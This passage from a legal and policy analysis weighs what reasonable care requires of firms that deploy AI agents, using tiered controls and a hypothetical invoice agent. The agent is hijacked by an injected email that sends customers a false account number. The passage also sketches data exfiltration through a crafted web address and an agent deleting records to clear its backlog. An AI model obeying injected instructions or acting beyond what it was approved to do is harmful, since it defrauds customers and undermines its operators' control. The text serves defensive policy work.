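The agreement carries less weight than three separate endorsements would. CISA and the National Security Agency helped write both the May guidance and the October practices, and NIST wrote or helped write the other two documents in the table. The agencies also draw on the same older security principles. Their agreement is good evidence of what security experts currently recommend, but it does not show that each measure works well for agents.

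The advice is weakest on keeping credentials from reaching the model. NIST warns about keys left in configuration files and agents that ask users for passwords, and the six agencies criticise poorly protected keys, but neither says outright that credentials must never reach the model. A court would have stronger grounds to expect a firm to protect its keys than to expect it to buy a particular vault.

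Some security measures are worth requiring despite little experimental support because they cost little. For example, a court or regulator doesn't need a controlled trial to require that a firm know how to cancel its agent's bank access. It would need better evidence to require an expensive monitoring system.

### A baseline that rises with the possible harm

The minimum requirements should depend on the worst harm the agent's access could do to other people. All nine measures would be excessive for an assistant that looks up train times and not enough for an agent that controls a furnace. Each level in the table below adds to the requirements of the one above it.

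| What the agent can do | Measures before access |
|---|---|
| Read public or harmless information | The product's standard protections and read-only permission |
| Read confidential records | Its own identity, access only to the records it needs, short-lived and protected credentials, approved network destinations, and logs |
| Contact outsiders or change shared records | Limits on recipients and changes, approval for risky or irreversible actions, and a tested way to cut off access |
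| Move money | Approved payees and spending limits enforced outside the model, with a separate check on every new or changed account |
| Control equipment | Physical safety limits that do not depend on the agent, a manual override, a supervised trial and a specialist's review |

A deployer should classify the agent by its combined permissions. For example, an agent that can read a confidential mailbox and open web pages belongs at the third level because it can contact outsiders, even though it may look read-only. A hijacker could make it open a web address that contains text copied from the emails, which would send that text to the website's owner.

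This baseline is more permissive than the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If a court treated that advice as the legal minimum, any firm whose agent paid bills might be judged careless however well it controlled the payments, so it would have no legal reason to choose a safer design. A graded rule would let firms use agents for riskier work if they adopted stronger controls.

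Agents that control equipment need different treatment because stopping them can be dangerous. The six agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That is sensible for a payment, and probably for a boiler, but a pump that protects a building from flooding may need to keep running. The deployer therefore has to decide in advance what the equipment should do if the agent fails. Courts are also more likely to recognise a duty where agents control equipment, since the harm could be physical.

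### How a court might judge the invoice agent

Suppose that in September 2026 a thief's email hijacks the invoice agent, which then sends the firm's customers a false account number. The customers lose $100,000. The firm had never tested the agent and had let it use the owner's login. The agent could also send emails from the mailbox, although it only needed to read invoices. Its bank token had narrow permissions, so the firm itself lost no money.

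The shared login was poor practice, but an agent with its own login and the same permissions would have sent the same emails. A token that expired every evening would not have helped either if the hijacking happened during the working day. Even if the customers proved that the firm ignored both recommendations, they might not be able to show that either omission caused their loss.

Their best argument would be about the permission to send. Suppose the owner could have switched it off in a few minutes, at a cost of $20 in working time. Using Hand's formula, the firm would be careless if the yearly probability of the hijacking was higher than

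$20 ÷ $100,000 = 0.02%

That is one chance in 5,000. A court would not need to know whether the real risk was 0.5 or 2 per cent, because the precaution would be worth its cost either way. This approach avoids the need for reliable incident data, but it works only for cheap measures that would prevent most of the loss.

The firm would have a better defence if the agent needed to send emails, for example to tell customers when their payments were due. The customers would then have to identify another precaution, such as the email filter in the earlier example, which was worth its cost only if the yearly risk was above about 1 per cent. Some products might offer a cheaper option, such as a fixed message in which the agent can change only the date. If the firm's product did, it would be hard to justify letting the agent write freely.

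Different measures would matter if the thief had copied the mailbox token from a shared folder. The customers could complain that the token was badly protected and remained valid for months. Suppose they lost $60,000 before the firm noticed and another $40,000 during the four days it took the firm to find out how to cancel the token. The lack of a plan for revoking access would explain only the $40,000, but poor storage of the token could explain the whole loss.

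If the agent had deleted supplier records to clear its backlog, the court would ask why the agent had permission to delete anything. By September 2026, the Australian notice had warned small businesses about agents that complete a task in ways the user did not approve, which could weaken any claim by the firm that nobody could have expected the deletion.

A firm that connected its agent in January 2026 could point out that most of this guidance did not yet exist. That would help if the loss happened in February, but much less if it happened in September, because the firm could have narrowed the permissions at any time.

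### Whether voluntary guidance can prove a breach

American courts often admit safety standards and government recommendations as evidence of what reasonable care requires, usually with an expert to explain them. Failing to follow voluntary guidance is not negligence per se, which requires a breach of a statute or, in many states, a regulation. Following it does not guarantee a defence, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a court can find a common practice careless.

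Guidance is most useful for proving that people knew about a danger and had a practical way to reduce it. If a firm said that narrow, short-lived tokens were still experimental, the customers' lawyer could cite NIST's August statement that the means to issue them already existed. The firm could still show that its own bank did not offer them.

The firm could point out that the six agencies wrote their guidance for larger organisations and describe it as general material, not legal advice. The guidance also contains so many practices that a victim's lawyer could nearly always find one the firm had missed. Judges in *LabMD* had a similar worry, that the FTC could always ask for one more measure.

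A fair court would focus on the precaution that would have prevented the loss, and ask whether official sources had recommended it for similar agents and whether a firm of that size could have used it. By that standard, a small firm could easily be careless for leaving its agent with an email-sending permission it never needed, but would rarely be so for lacking cryptographic proof that the agent was running unmodified code, even though the six agencies also recommend such proof.

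If every recommendation could become evidence in a lawsuit, businesses would have a reason to press agencies for vaguer advice, and agencies might hesitate to suggest measures that are not yet proven. A legislature could reduce this pressure by making a short list of measures mandatory and leaving the rest as advice. Ohio's safe harbour, which rewards compliance without requiring it, is another approach.

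### Compliance on paper

A checklist can also lead firms to produce documents instead of security. A questionnaire would record least privilege as present at a firm that has adopted the policy, even if its agent still holds a key to the whole bank account. It would also record payment approval as present at a firm where the owner must approve every payment but clicks "allow" without reading. NIST warns that people learn this habit when they get too many requests.

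New York's Part 500 requires companies to certify each year that they have complied or admit that they have not. In 2021 the Department of Financial Services fined National Securities Corporation $3 million after finding that it had certified compliance without fully implementing multi-factor authentication. The regulator could punish the certification as an additional violation, but the certification had not made the company secure.

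A court or regulator should ask for evidence that the controls worked. Before launch, the firm could instruct the agent to pay a small sum to an account not on the approved list and to email an address it should not be able to reach. It could then revoke the agent's token and time how long access takes to stop. The owner could record the results on one page and repeat the tests whenever the firm adds a tool or changes a permission.

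The owner can run these tests by ordering the agent to make the forbidden payment, which takes no skill at writing hostile emails. If the bank refuses the payment when the agent is obeying its owner, it should also refuse when the agent is obeying a thief. The tests cannot show whether the agent will misuse a permission it legitimately has, so the firm would still need someone to check unusual payments and messages.
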